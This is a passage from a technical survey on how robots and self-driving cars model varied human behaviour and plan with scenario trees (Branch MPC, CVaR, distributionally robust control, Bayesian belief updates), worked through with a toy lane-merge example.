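| 0 | 14% | 16% | 101 seconds |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 2,280 seconds |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 6,465 seconds |

At T = 0, the robot allowed for both objectives but almost no mistakes. Real people often forgot to fetch the component, and when they went back for it, the robot got stuck. Variation in how people pursued their goal therefore mattered a great deal, even though the designers had framed the task around what people wanted. The gap between 81% and 75% is about five rounds in eighty, too few to tell which of the two higher temperatures describes people better.

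You and your colleagues needed no recordings of people, because you derived the models from the task and the objectives. But someone has to list the objectives, and none of the models in this family covers a person who wants to repair one device and then take a break.

### How far ahead the driver reasons

People who want the same thing may also differ in how much thought they give to what others will do. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) applies level-k reasoning to traffic. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering anyone's reasoning. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 traffic, a level-2 driver to level-1 traffic, and so on.

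Suppose that in the toy merge both sides choose at the same moment, that a level-0 driver always holds speed, and that a level-0 car always merges. A level-1 driver expects the car to merge and so yields. A level-1 car expects the driver to hold speed and so waits. A level-2 driver expects the car to wait and so holds speed. By the same reasoning, a level-3 driver yields. Each further step of reasoning reverses the driver's behaviour, even though the rewards stay the same.

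The family stays small because people rarely reason many steps ahead. The 2020 study cites experiments in which people reached level 3 at most. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) gives each driver both a level and a rationality parameter. The designer still has to write the level-0 rule, and every higher level depends on it. That rule may matter more than the higher levels. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) found that a sufficiently rich level-0 model captured most of what drivers did in two large datasets of real traffic.

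### Strategies learned from encounters

In every family so far, somebody decides in advance what people want or how they reason. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey have the robot learn from its own experience how people differ. Their algorithm, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that a person keeps to one strategy, z, during an encounter and then changes it by some rule, φ. The robot observes neither z nor φ. When a person and a robot build matching towers, for example, z might be the block that the person will pick, and φ might be "pick whatever the robot picked last time".

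RILI uses four neural networks to estimate them:

1. An encoder turns the record of one encounter, made up of the robot's own states, actions and rewards, into ten numbers that stand for z.
2. A decoder takes those ten numbers and the robot's movements and tries to reproduce the rewards that the robot received. Training reduces the error, which forces z to contain whatever it was about the person that affected the reward.
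3. Another encoder takes the values of z from the last four encounters and produces ten numbers that stand for φ.
4. A predictor combines z, φ and the latest encounter to forecast the next z, along with a measure of uncertainty.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses the robot's actions from the current state and these estimates. The designers specify the robot's reward and the four-encounter window, and the robot learns the rest. It cannot learn about differences between people that do not appear in its own record. If one driver yields willingly and another yields angrily, both get the same z until the angry one behaves differently.

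The learned numbers also don't correspond to named traits. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) favors parameters such as risk sensitivity and depth of reasoning, because a test engineer can use them to construct a particular driver, such as a distracted one with a high tolerance for risk. *AToM* (2025) argues that neither explicit categories nor learned distributions explain why people change over repeated interactions.

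Parekh and Losey compared RILI with LILI, an earlier method that assumes everyone changes strategy by the same rule. In a virtual game of tag, 22 people took turns hiding on a circle from a pursuer with no prior experience of the game. Over 15,000 rounds, RILI's pursuer caught people 37% more often than LILI's, although it received no signal when the player changed. In early trials, everyone fled to the opposite side of the circle, so Parekh and Losey limited how far people could move, which made some of the variety among players artificial.

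The tower-building study tested faster adaptation. The robot first trained on 10,000 encounters with simulated people who were competitive, collaborative or independent. It then had 30 encounters with each of 11 real people. The LILI robot reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, which is a safe guess for a robot that can't predict the person. RILI matched the person's choice more often than LILI did with 10 of the 11. The exception was someone who, with RILI, worked from the ends of the row towards the middle, a pattern missing from the simulated training. Participants were told to choose a pattern and keep to it, so the study shows that RILI can identify a person's rule, but not whether it can follow one that changes.

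### What RILI's bound covers

Parekh and Losey also give a formula for how well a trained robot should do with new people. Suppose that the robot has met N people and that its average cost with them is C_seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost over the whole population satisfies

C_new ≤ C_seen + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P, the learned distribution over z and φ, has moved from P₀, the standard normal distribution the robot started with. The guarantee weakens as P moves further from P₀ and strengthens as the robot meets more people.

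Even if the KL term were zero, a 95% bound would add 0.49 to the measured cost after 10 people and 0.26 after 40. Reducing the addition to 0.1 would take about 330 people. In simulation, Parekh and Losey trained robots with 10, 20, 30 and 40 partners and tested each robot on 1,000 new partners. The measured cost stayed below the bound every time.

The bound holds only if the new people come from the same distribution as the N people the robot has already met. It therefore doesn't apply to a robot that trains with students on one campus and then works in a factory, or to a population that changes because of the robot, as drivers may after a fleet has been on the road for a year. When Parekh and Losey gave the robot four new rules of evasion collected in an online survey, its performance dropped at once and recovered over 1,000 further encounters. The bound doesn't cover that drop, and it doesn't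 cover the recovery either, because it assumes that learning has stopped.

A good average can also include a few very bad encounters, which matter more on a motorway than in a game of tag. In addition, the standard theorem behind the formula requires the cost function to be fixed before anyone samples the N people, but here the cost depends on a policy that the robot learned from those same people. The KL term counts only the movement in z and φ. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the formula that RILI performs well with new partners.

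### Separately trained predictors

An ensemble is a set of predictors that have the same design but are trained separately. To build one as described in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), an engineer draws several training sets at random from the same data, with replacement, and trains a network on each from a different random start. The engineer chooses the design and the number of networks, and the data determine everything else. Where the networks disagree, the data probably contained too little information to settle the prediction.

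The members of an ensemble don't represent different kinds of people, however. If 70% of drivers yield and there are plenty of recordings, every network will learn to predict a 70% chance of yielding, so the networks will agree even though the drivers differ.

Combining the forecasts can lose more information. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, train three networks to forecast where pedestrians will walk and merge their outputs into one bell curve. Its variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks were merged this way, and one predicted that a pedestrian would be a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the merged curve would have a standard deviation of about 1.02 metres. It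 would peak in the middle, where neither network predicts the pedestrian will be. This may be good enough for a robot that only needs to keep its distance, but not for one whose plan depends on which way the person will go.

All the networks can also be wrong together. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. The prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while the disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. None of the networks used the block's responses to earlier pushes, so none detected the change. The experiment did not involve people, but networks that ignore how a driver has reacted to the car so far would miss a change in the driver's behavior in the same way.

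### Does a more realistic model make a better robot?

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's resemblance to real people, which seems a natural basis for choosing the members of a family, predicts its usefulness. They built eight models of highway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object, and trained robot policies with each one as the simulated partner. They then tested every policy against versions of all the models in the same domain, most of them fitted to separate recordings.

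None of the measures of realism reliably identified the best training partner. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the statistical distribution of simulated movements with that of real ones. In the handover task, the worst of the six models scored best on this measure under all 14 ways of representing the movements. In the highway task, the best model, or one almost as good, scored best in six of the nine settings that used learned features.

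A policy can score higher when trained with a different driver model from the one used to test it. A policy trained with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, scored 26.9 when tested against that same model, but policies trained with five other models scored higher on the same test. Three of the five were neural networks whose simulated drivers crashed in 45% to 63% of runs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot can learn to cope with difficulty from awkward partners, as long as their behaviour keeps some structure. Drivers who accelerated and steered at random made poor training partners.

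No real person took part in the tests. The overall scores average over all the simulated drivers, including the random ones, which favours policies that can handle erratic traffic. The result for the Intelligent Driver Model avoids this problem because it compares policies against one kind of driver. Jiang and colleagues used their models as training partners, and a model that a planner uses for predictions may need to be more accurate. Still, a designer has reason to judge a family of models by how well the robot performs with it, and to consider including some models that few real people resemble.

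### How large the family should be

A small family of models describes some people poorly. With only "always yields" and "never yields", the controller has no good description of a driver who yields four times in five. Adding models can fill such gaps, but Li and Bar-Shalom warned in *Mode-set adaptation in multiple-model estimators for hybrid systems* (1992) that it can also make an estimate worse. In *Multiple-model estimation with variable structure* (1996), they showed theoretically that too many models can be as bad as too few, even ignoring the extra computation.

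A large family of models takes longer to narrow down. If one model gives a 90% chance of yielding and another gives 10%, a single observation shifts the odds between them by a factor of nine. If they give 80% and 70%, the same shift takes about 85 encounters on average. This delay may not matter much, because models that are hard to tell apart often lead to similar actions. In the toy merge, though, merging has a positive average reward only if the chance of yielding is above 77%, which is true under the 80% model but not the 70% model.

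Another drawback is that the more unusual the people a designer includes, the more often the robot will hold back from ordinary ones. Suppose that the car merges only if merging has a positive average reward under every model it has not ruled out. If the designer adds a model of a driver who yields half the time, and merging has an average reward of −3.5 under that model, the car will not merge ahead of anyone until it has ruled that model out.

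Covering more varied people also takes more computation. The planner by You et al. took 64 times as long with its most varied people as with its least varied. Görür et al. say that models with hidden intentions scale poorly as the number of intentions grows, which is one reason they select from a library.

Landau and colleagues describe a control engineering scheme that keeps the list of models short without accepting a poor fit, by combining a few fixed models with one adjustable model. The controller first switches to the fixed model with the smallest error, then tunes the adjustable model and switches to it once its error is smaller still. This helps when a system changes suddenly and by a large amount, since a single adjustable model may perform badly while it adapts. For the merging car, the fixed models might be a cautious and an aggressive driver, with the adjustable model covering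 everyone in between.

### Is a family only one large model?

Mathematically, a family of models with a parameter is one model with an extra unknown. You et al. combine their models of people into one before planning, and RILI uses a single predictor for everybody. If "any single human model" is bound to fail, as Sagheb et al. say, these approaches might seem bound to fail too.

A fixed model and a family of models differ in what they predict after the robot has observed the person. Suppose that 70% of drivers always yield and 30% never do. A fixed model gives every driver a 70% chance of yielding at every encounter. A family with two members, one for each type of driver, also predicts 70% for a driver the car has never met. If that driver yields, the fixed model still predicts 70% for the next encounter, so merging is still worth −0.9 on average. The family now predicts 100%, so merging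 is worth 3.

The fixed model and the family also make different predictions about data that an engineer could collect. The fixed model predicts that a driver yields twice in a row 49% of the time, while the family predicts 70%. They differ because the family includes an unknown that belongs to the particular person and carries over from one observation to the next. The engineer can write this unknown as a list, a parameter or a hidden variable. A fixed model has no such unknown, even if it allows for many random responses.

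The objection is mathematically correct, and it applies equally to Sagheb and colleagues' own framework, which an engineer could write as one model with hidden variables. The members of a family can also share a mistake, just as a single model can contain one. Every modeled person in You and colleagues' family wants the devices repaired, and adding a thousand more who want the same would not help the robot with someone who doesn't.

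## Planning for several responses at once

A family of models gives the controller several predictions of what a driver will do, but the car can carry out only one action at a time. The controller has to choose that action using its belief, which assigns a probability to each model. How it gets those probabilities is a separate problem.

### One merge, three responses

In this hypothetical merge, the driver may yield, ignore the car, or accelerate to contest the gap. The numbers are costs, so lower is better.

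| | Driver yields | Driver ignores the car | Driver contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Edge over first | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Edging over means moving up to the lane line without crossing it. This has a cost of 1 and reveals the driver's response, and the car then takes whichever of the other two actions has the lower cost. It merges if the driver yields, for a total cost of 1, or ignores it, for a total of 5. It waits if the driver contests, for a total of 7.

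If the probabilities of the three responses are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected costs are:

merge now: 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.8

wait: 6

edge over: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.4

A planner that uses only the most likely model assumes that the driver will yield, and merges. A worst-case planner compares the highest possible cost of each action, which is 20 for merging, 6 for waiting and 7 for edging over, and waits. A planner that minimises expected cost edges over. All three use the same family of models and the same belief, so the family alone does not determine what the car does.

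With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the expected costs are 9.2 for merging, 6 for waiting and 4.6 for edging over. The most likely response is now that the driver contests, so the planner that uses only the most likely model switches from merging to waiting. The expected-cost planner still edges over, and the expected cost of doing so is now 1.4 lower than that of the next best action, up from 0.4.

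Edging over is useful because the car learns how the other driver will respond. If it could learn this at no added cost, its expected cost would be 1.4 with the first set of probabilities and 3.6 with the second. Learning the response therefore lowers the expected cost by 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4 in the first case and 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 in the second. If drivers reacted more slowly, so that edging over cost 2, the car should merge at once in the first case and still edge over in the second.

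A planner that compares only fixed sequences of actions would never edge over. Edging over and then merging costs 1, 5 or 21, which averages 3.8, and edging over and then waiting always costs 7. Each is worse than merging or waiting without edging over first. Replanning doesn't solve this, because the car gets no new information until it edges over. The planner can value edging over correctly only if its plan has a different continuation for each response.

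### Building the tree

A plan of this kind is a scenario tree, with a shared first part and a separate branch for each way the person may respond. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out that following only the most probable path through such a tree ignores the variety in what people may do.

To build a tree, the controller first selects the responses to plan for and predicts the driver's movement under each. It then sets a branching time, the moment by which it expects to be able to tell the responses apart. Next, it makes one copy of the car's planned trajectory for each response and requires the copies to be identical up to the branching time. Write u(k, i) for the car's action at step k if the driver gives response i, and k_b for the last shared step. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal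 Predictions with Branch MPC*, state the constraint as:

u(k, i) = u(k, j) for all responses i and j, and every step k from 0 to k_b

The plans for different responses must start with the same action. Without this constraint, the plan for a driver who yields and the plan for one who does not would start with different actions, and the car would have no way to choose between them. Engineers call it a non-anticipativity constraint because it prevents the plan from using information the car does not have yet.

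The optimiser then chooses all the actions in the tree together. If J_i is the total cost along branch i and p_i is the probability of response i, it minimises

p_1 J_1 + p_2 J_2 + … + p_n J_n

subject to the dynamics and any safety limits on each branch. The shared actions affect every J_i, so they have to be a compromise. Each later action only has to suit one response.

The car replans at every step, so it carries out only the first action, which all the branches share. The branches help the optimiser choose a good first action because they let it account for the options that action leaves open.

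A tree involves more decisions than a single plan. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) plans 5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, with five shared steps followed by four branches of 45 steps each. The planner therefore chooses 5 + 4 × 45 = 185 actions, compared with 50 in a single plan.

### When to branch

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the branching time as a balance between two errors. If it is too early, the plan assumes knowledge that the car will not have. For example, a car might approach at a speed from which it can stop only if it recognises a contesting driver within half a second, when recognition takes a second and a half. If the branching time is too late, the shared part of the plan must suit every response for longer than necessary,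 and the car drives too cautiously. If it is beyond the planning horizon, the tree becomes a single plan that must suit every response.

A common shortcut is to assume that the person's response will be clear by the next planning cycle. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) takes this approach. The planner then needs no model of what the car will observe, and the tree separates into nearly independent problems. However, in the merging example, this assumes that the driver's response will become clear whether or not the car edges over, so the plan gains nothing from edging over to reveal it. The tree can account for the information gained by edging over only if its branching depends on what the car does, and deliberate probing relies on this dependence.

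Sometimes the car must choose a plan before it is sure enough what other road users will do. In a simulation by Bouzidi and colleagues, a car turning at an intersection with 12 other road users needed 1.7 seconds to become sure enough. It had one plan to speed up and another to slow down, but both stayed possible for only 0.9 seconds. The planner therefore replaced the more ambitious plan with a more cautious one that stayed possible for longer, and the car completed its turn. A version without this check could not cross safely.

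The controller also needs a rule for when to stop planning for a response. As an illustration, Zheng and colleagues mention treating the person's response as known once its probability exceeds 0.95. But a fixed threshold ignores how bad the less likely responses would be. A 5% chance that the driver contests the merge adds 1 to the expected cost of merging if contesting has a cost of 20, but 50 if it leads to a crash with a cost of 1,000.

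### Branch MPC

The method's current form comes from *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021). *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* traces planning over trees to a 1998 paper by Scokaert and Mayne, whose planner optimised for the worst case. Chen and colleagues added probabilities that depend on the robot's planned movements.

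They represent the other driver by a short list of policies, such as keeping speed, slowing down and changing lane. Each branching point has one branch per policy, with the weight

w_branch = w_parent × P(policy | x, z)

where x and z are the predicted states of the robot and the other driver at that point. If the driver keeps speed with probability 0.6 at the first branching point, and then slows down with probability 0.5 at the second, the branch for that sequence has a weight of 0.3.

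Because the weights depend on the car's plan, the optimiser can lower the expected cost by preparing better for each response or by making high-cost responses less likely. In one simulation, the car was trying to overtake another car that might change lane and block it. The car first nudged forward, which reduced the predicted probability of a lane change, and after about 2.5 seconds it overtook.

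This manoeuvre resembles edging over, but here the car nudged forward to influence the other driver. It could not learn about the driver by doing so, because Chen and colleagues' controller does not learn from past observations. The nudge works only if drivers respond to the car's position as the formula for P predicts. Chen and colleagues wrote that formula by hand, making a policy less likely the further it would take the other driver past a safety limit. The simulated driver chose its policies using the same formula, so the test could not show whether a real driver would be deterred.

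For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried a robust planner that looked for a single trajectory that would avoid the other car whatever it did. The car using this planner stayed behind and never overtook. In a simulated merge, the car using the tree planned to accelerate if the other driver slowed down and to drop back if the other driver kept speed. It eventually let the other driver go first. They also tested the tree method on a four-legged robot that had to get past another walking robot, steered remotely by a person. The first robot planned to walk straight on if the other stopped and to sidestep if it kept going.

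### Four ways to score a plan

Expected cost is one of four common criteria for choosing between plans. With J_i and p_i as before, and q_i for an alternative set of probabilities, they are:

| Criterion | Cost that the planner minimises |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | Σ p_i J_i |
| Worst case | the largest J_i |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | the largest Σ q_i J_i for which every q_i is between 0 and p_i/α, and the q_i sum to 1 |
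| Distributionally robust cost | the largest Σ q_i J_i for any q in a set A |

CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The formula computes it by increasing the probabilities of the most costly responses, each by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 1 no probability can increase, so CVaR equals the expected cost. As α approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most costly response, and CVaR becomes the worst-case cost.

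With the first set of probabilities in the merging example, α changes the decision as follows.

| α | Merge now | Wait | Edge over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 7 |

The car edges over when α is above 0.2 and waits when α is lower. Chen and colleagues saw a similar change in their overtaking simulation, where the car overtook with α at 0.9 and stayed behind with α at 0.1, much like the robust planner.

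Distributionally robust control includes the other three criteria as special cases. *Distributionally Robust Control with Constraints on Linear Unidimensional Projections* (Tzikas, Fiechtner et al., 2025) defines it as minimising the expected cost under whichever probability distribution in an ambiguity set (A in the table) makes that cost highest. If A contains only the controller's belief, the result is the expected cost. If A contains every possible distribution, the result is the worst case. If A contains every distribution in which no probability exceeds 1/α times its value in the controller's belief, the result is CVaR.

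A designer can choose other sets, such as one that allows up to 0.1 of the probability in the merging example to belong to a different response. The most harmful change moves 0.1 from yielding to contesting, which raises the expected cost of merging from 2.8 to 4.8 and that of edging over from 2.4 to 3.0. Edging over remains the best action until the possible error reaches 0.6. Its expected cost is lower than that of merging and depends much less on having the right probabilities.

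Expected cost is a sensible criterion when the robot has many similar encounters, no single outcome is very bad, and plenty of data support the probabilities. It suits a delivery robot that loses a few seconds whenever it misjudges someone in a corridor. When the designer can list the possible responses but has no basis for their probabilities, or when one outcome is unacceptable, planning for the worst case is safer. However, one unlikely response can then determine how the robot behaves towards everyone.

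CVaR works well when the belief is roughly right and bad outcomes deserve extra weight. It has only one number to tune, α, but the task doesn't determine whether α should be 0.2 or 0.3. With a distributionally robust cost, the designer can derive the size of the set from evidence about how wrong the belief may be. CVaR gives no weight to a response that the belief rules out, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. A distributionally robust cost can give such a response some weight if the designer chooses a set that allows it. Neither criterion covers a response that has no branch in the tree.

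### Two reasons for excessive caution

A robust planner without a tree can be too cautious because it evaluates each plan by its worst outcome and uses a single plan for all of the person's possible responses. Comparisons between robust planners and Branch MPC often change both factors at once.

In the merging example, the worst-case planner waits even with a tree, because if it edged over and the driver contested, it would incur a cost of 1 and still have to wait. But suppose a pedestrian may step left or right, and passing on the wrong side has a cost of 20. Slowing down has a cost of 1 and reveals which side will be free. A single plan then has a worst-case cost of 20, while a tree has a worst-case cost of 1. A worst-case planner will accept a cost to gain information when that information improves its worst outcome.

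A tree can also make strict safety limits less restrictive, because the car only has to keep a safe continuation available for each response. Qi and colleagues require a minimum distance between the cars on every branch, whatever its probability. If merging ahead of a contesting driver would break such a limit, the car cannot merge at once under either set of probabilities, but it can still edge over.

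A branch can also represent a range of movements, since a driver who yields may brake gently or hard. In *Ellipsoidal partitions for improved multi-stage robust model predictive control*, Heinlein, Messerer and colleagues (2025) combine a tree with sets of possible states. They divide each set into parts so that the controller can treat each part differently, and demonstrate the method on a human-robot system.

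### Letting data set the amount of caution

In *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) base the size of the ambiguity set on the amount of data. They fit a model of how likely a person is to make each decision in a given situation. They use a result from learning theory to bound how far the fitted probabilities are likely to be from the true ones, and the set contains every distribution within that bound. With more data, the set shrinks and the planner becomes less cautious.

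In one simulation, a self-driving car and a human driver each approach a crossing from 15 metres away at 20 kilometres per hour. The human either brakes or drives through. The tree branches at each of six one-second steps, giving 64 paths. The planner may accept a 10% risk of coming too close.

| Planner | Expected cost | Car crosses first | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0% |
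| Distributionally robust, 1,000 observations | 45.32 | 50.00% | about 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 1 million observations | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust, 1 billion observations | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
| True probabilities known | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 1,000 observations. The worst-case planner gives up a lot of performance to guard against sequences of decisions that almost never happen, and even a rough estimate of the probabilities is enough to give those sequences little weight.

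The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings of the simulation, the limit on the error in the fitted model is

r = (18/√n) × (2 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))

where n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The ambiguity set then contains the true probabilities in a given situation with a probability of at least (1 − √r)(1 − δ). At 1,000 observations r is above 1 for any δ, so the guarantee is empty. With δ at 5%, it is about 67% for a million observations and 90% for a billion. The good performance with 1,000 observations is therefore a result of the simulation, which the theory does not promise. Börve and colleagues themselves suggest that their bounds may be too conservative.

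In the simulation, the planner also has an exact model of how the human brakes or drives through, so only the choice between the two is uncertain. It would not have this advantage on a road. But the car planned only once, at the start, which probably made every planner look worse than it would in use.

### How the tree grows

If each of P people has m possible responses at each of b branching times, the tree has m^(P × b) paths.

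| People | Responses each | Branching times | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 729 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 32,768 |

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of people and branching times, but more slowly with the number of responses considered for each person. Chen and colleagues solved a tree with three responses and two branching times within 100 milliseconds, but only for one other car. They expected their method to be less practical with several cars.

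The simplest remedy is to branch only at the beginning. Qi and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead but branch only over the first two, which reduces 32,768 paths to four. After the second step, each path follows a single predicted response. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses the same approach. Such a plan cannot account for a driver who changes their mind later, although replanning partly makes up for this.

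Bouzidi and colleagues reduce the number of branches by checking which predictions require the car to act differently. For each prediction, their planner calculates a driving corridor, which is the space the car could reach over time without hitting anyone. The corridors for another driver braking gently and braking hard may be almost the same, in which case one branch can serve both. At each time step, the planner divides the area two corridors share by the total area they cover, then multiplies these ratios over the whole horizon. If the product is above a threshold, it replaces both corridors with their intersection, which is safe under either prediction.

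The product falls quickly. An overlap of 99% at each of 40 steps gives about 67%, but an overlap of 90% gives only about 1.5%. A threshold that works for one planning horizon may therefore be wrong for a longer one.

They tested the method in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest prediction only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
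| One plan for four predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Four branches, without combining corridors | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
| Two branches, after combining corridors | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Three branches, after combining corridors | 96% | 4% | 0% | 99 ms |

As the merging example suggests, the planner that uses only the most likely prediction collides, and the one with a single plan for all predictions gives up most often. A third branch took more time and didn't increase the number of successful merges. But the difference between 92% and 96% is only four runs, and a planner with no collisions in 100 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The method also can't keep every prediction when more corridors remain than the planner has branches. It then drops the least likely corridors, which may be the dangerous ones.

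### Several people and several branching times

People reveal their intentions at different times. Suppose a cyclist and a pedestrian each have two possible intentions, and the cyclist's becomes clear after one second and the pedestrian's after two. If the tree branches for both after one second, the car plans as if it will know the pedestrian's intention a second too early. If the tree branches only after two seconds, the plan doesn't use what the car has learned about the cyclist by then.

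*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate branching time. In this example, all four plans would be identical for the first second. They would then split into two pairs, one for each of the cyclist's intentions, and the plans in each pair would stay identical for another second. In 100 simulated encounters between three agents, the success rate rose from 66% with one branching time to 94% with separate ones. In the encounters that both methods completed, separate times also lowered the cost by 15%.

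Extra branching times make the problem harder to solve, but a different solver cut the average solution time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step. It solves the scenarios in parallel, compares the parts that should be the same, adds a penalty for any disagreement, and repeats until they match. It is still slow compared with the planner by Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, which makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds.

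The planner by Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues also handles a tree for two other cars, each with two possible behaviours. It alternates between improving the plan for the current probabilities and shifting the probabilities towards the branches where the plan does worst, until neither changes much. This minimises CVaR in an average of 25.9 milliseconds in one intersection scenario and 53.1 in another. The formulation by Chen and colleagues took 1,300.8 and 1,520.7 milliseconds on the same problems. Part of that gap may come from the software, since Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues wrote their own method in C++ and ran the older one with a general-purpose solver.

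### Solving large trees on graphics processors

The branches of a tree are largely independent after they separate, so they seem well suited to a graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations at once. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (Zhang, Lin and Grammatico, 2025) presents two solvers that use this structure. One handles the branches in parallel. The other also divides each branch into stretches of time and works on those in parallel.

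They compared both GPU solvers with a fast solver on an ordinary processor, using a chain of masses and springs with uncertain stiffness. For a tree with two paths, the GPU solvers took more than 6 and 17 times as long, mostly because of delays in reaching memory and moving data. For trees with 128 paths or more, the simpler GPU solver was up to 2.7 times faster than the ordinary processor. On a more powerful GPU, the solver that also divides up time was already faster than the ordinary processor at 16 paths, and its speed-up reached 2.8 times.

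A GPU would therefore slow down a merge that needs only two branches, as in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests. It starts to help when the plan must account for several people at once. But a speed-up of 2.8 times offsets little of the exponential growth in the number of paths. Adding one person with three possible responses triples that number, even if the tree branches only once.

### Using the expensive planner only when it matters

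Most of the time, nobody nearby is competing for the same space, and a simple planner is enough. Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose between three controllers at each step. The network is meant to select the simplest controller that would do nearly as well as the best, given the positions and speeds of both cars and the current belief about the other driver. The most advanced controller also accounts for how its actions will change that belief, which lets it probe the other driver deliberately.

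They ran 600 simulated merges, half with cautious drivers and half with aggressive ones. Every controller kept a safe distance in every run.

| Controller | Merged ahead of the driver | Trajectory cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.0% | 578.8 | 0.047 s |
| Tree that ignores the driver's reactions | 4.6% | 314.8 | 0.324 s |
| Tree that includes them | 24.6% | 109.7 | 0.431 s |
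| Tree with planned changes in belief | 43.0% | 68.9 | 1.148 s |
| Switching between three controllers | 44.8% | 72.3 | 0.313 s |

Branching alone had little effect on how often the car merged ahead of the driver. The rate rose much more when the tree also predicted how the driver would react to the car. A planner with many branches can still treat the driver as a moving obstacle that has several possible paths but doesn't react to the car.

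The switching controller used the most advanced planner in only 1.4% of steps, the tree with reactions in 42.3%, and the worst-case planner in 56.3%. The controller did almost as well as the most advanced planner in about a quarter of the time. The worst-case planner was useful near the merging point, once the order of the cars was clear and the main task was to keep them apart.

These savings do not yet make the controller fast enough to run in real time. Each simulated step lasted 0.05 seconds, but the switching controller took 0.313 seconds on average to plan it, and it planned only 0.75 seconds ahead. The simulated drivers also followed the same formula that the trees used to predict their reactions, so the simulations did not test the planners on responses that lacked a suitable branch.

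## Learning which model applies

In the merging example, the car began with a probability of 0.7 that the driver would yield, 0.2 that the driver would ignore it and 0.1 that the driver would contest the gap. A real controller has to estimate these probabilities itself. It can do this by watching what the driver does and by choosing actions that make the driver's reaction more informative.

### Updating the belief

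Bayes' rule revises the belief after each observation. Write b(m) for the probability of model m, and P(o | m) for the likelihood, which is the probability of observation o if model m is correct. Then

new b(m) = P(o | m) b(m) / Σ P(o | m′) b(m′)

where the sum runs over every model in the family, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car signals and the driver accelerates.

| | Yields | Ignores the car | Contests |
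|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of accelerating | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| New belief | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 0.175, and dividing each by that sum gives the last row. This one observation makes contesting the most likely response. It also raises the expected cost of merging immediately from 2.8 to 10.5, while the cost of waiting stays at 6. If the driver accelerates again, the belief becomes 0.02, 0.21 and 0.76.

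The rule treats every observation as independent evidence, which can mislead a robot with fast sensors. If the car reads the driver's acceleration ten times a second, one press of the pedal produces ten nearly identical readings, and the car becomes almost certain which model applies after a single event. The rule also compares the models only with each other, so their probabilities add up to 1 even when none of them fits the driver well.

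### When the driver changes

A long run of consistent behaviour makes a belief slow to change. Suppose the family contains only "yields" and "contests", and the car observes one reaction per encounter. A yielding driver brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.05, and a contesting driver has the reverse probabilities. Each time the driver brakes, the odds in favour of "yields" grow by a factor of 16. If the odds start even and the driver brakes in ten encounters in a row, they reach about a trillion to one.

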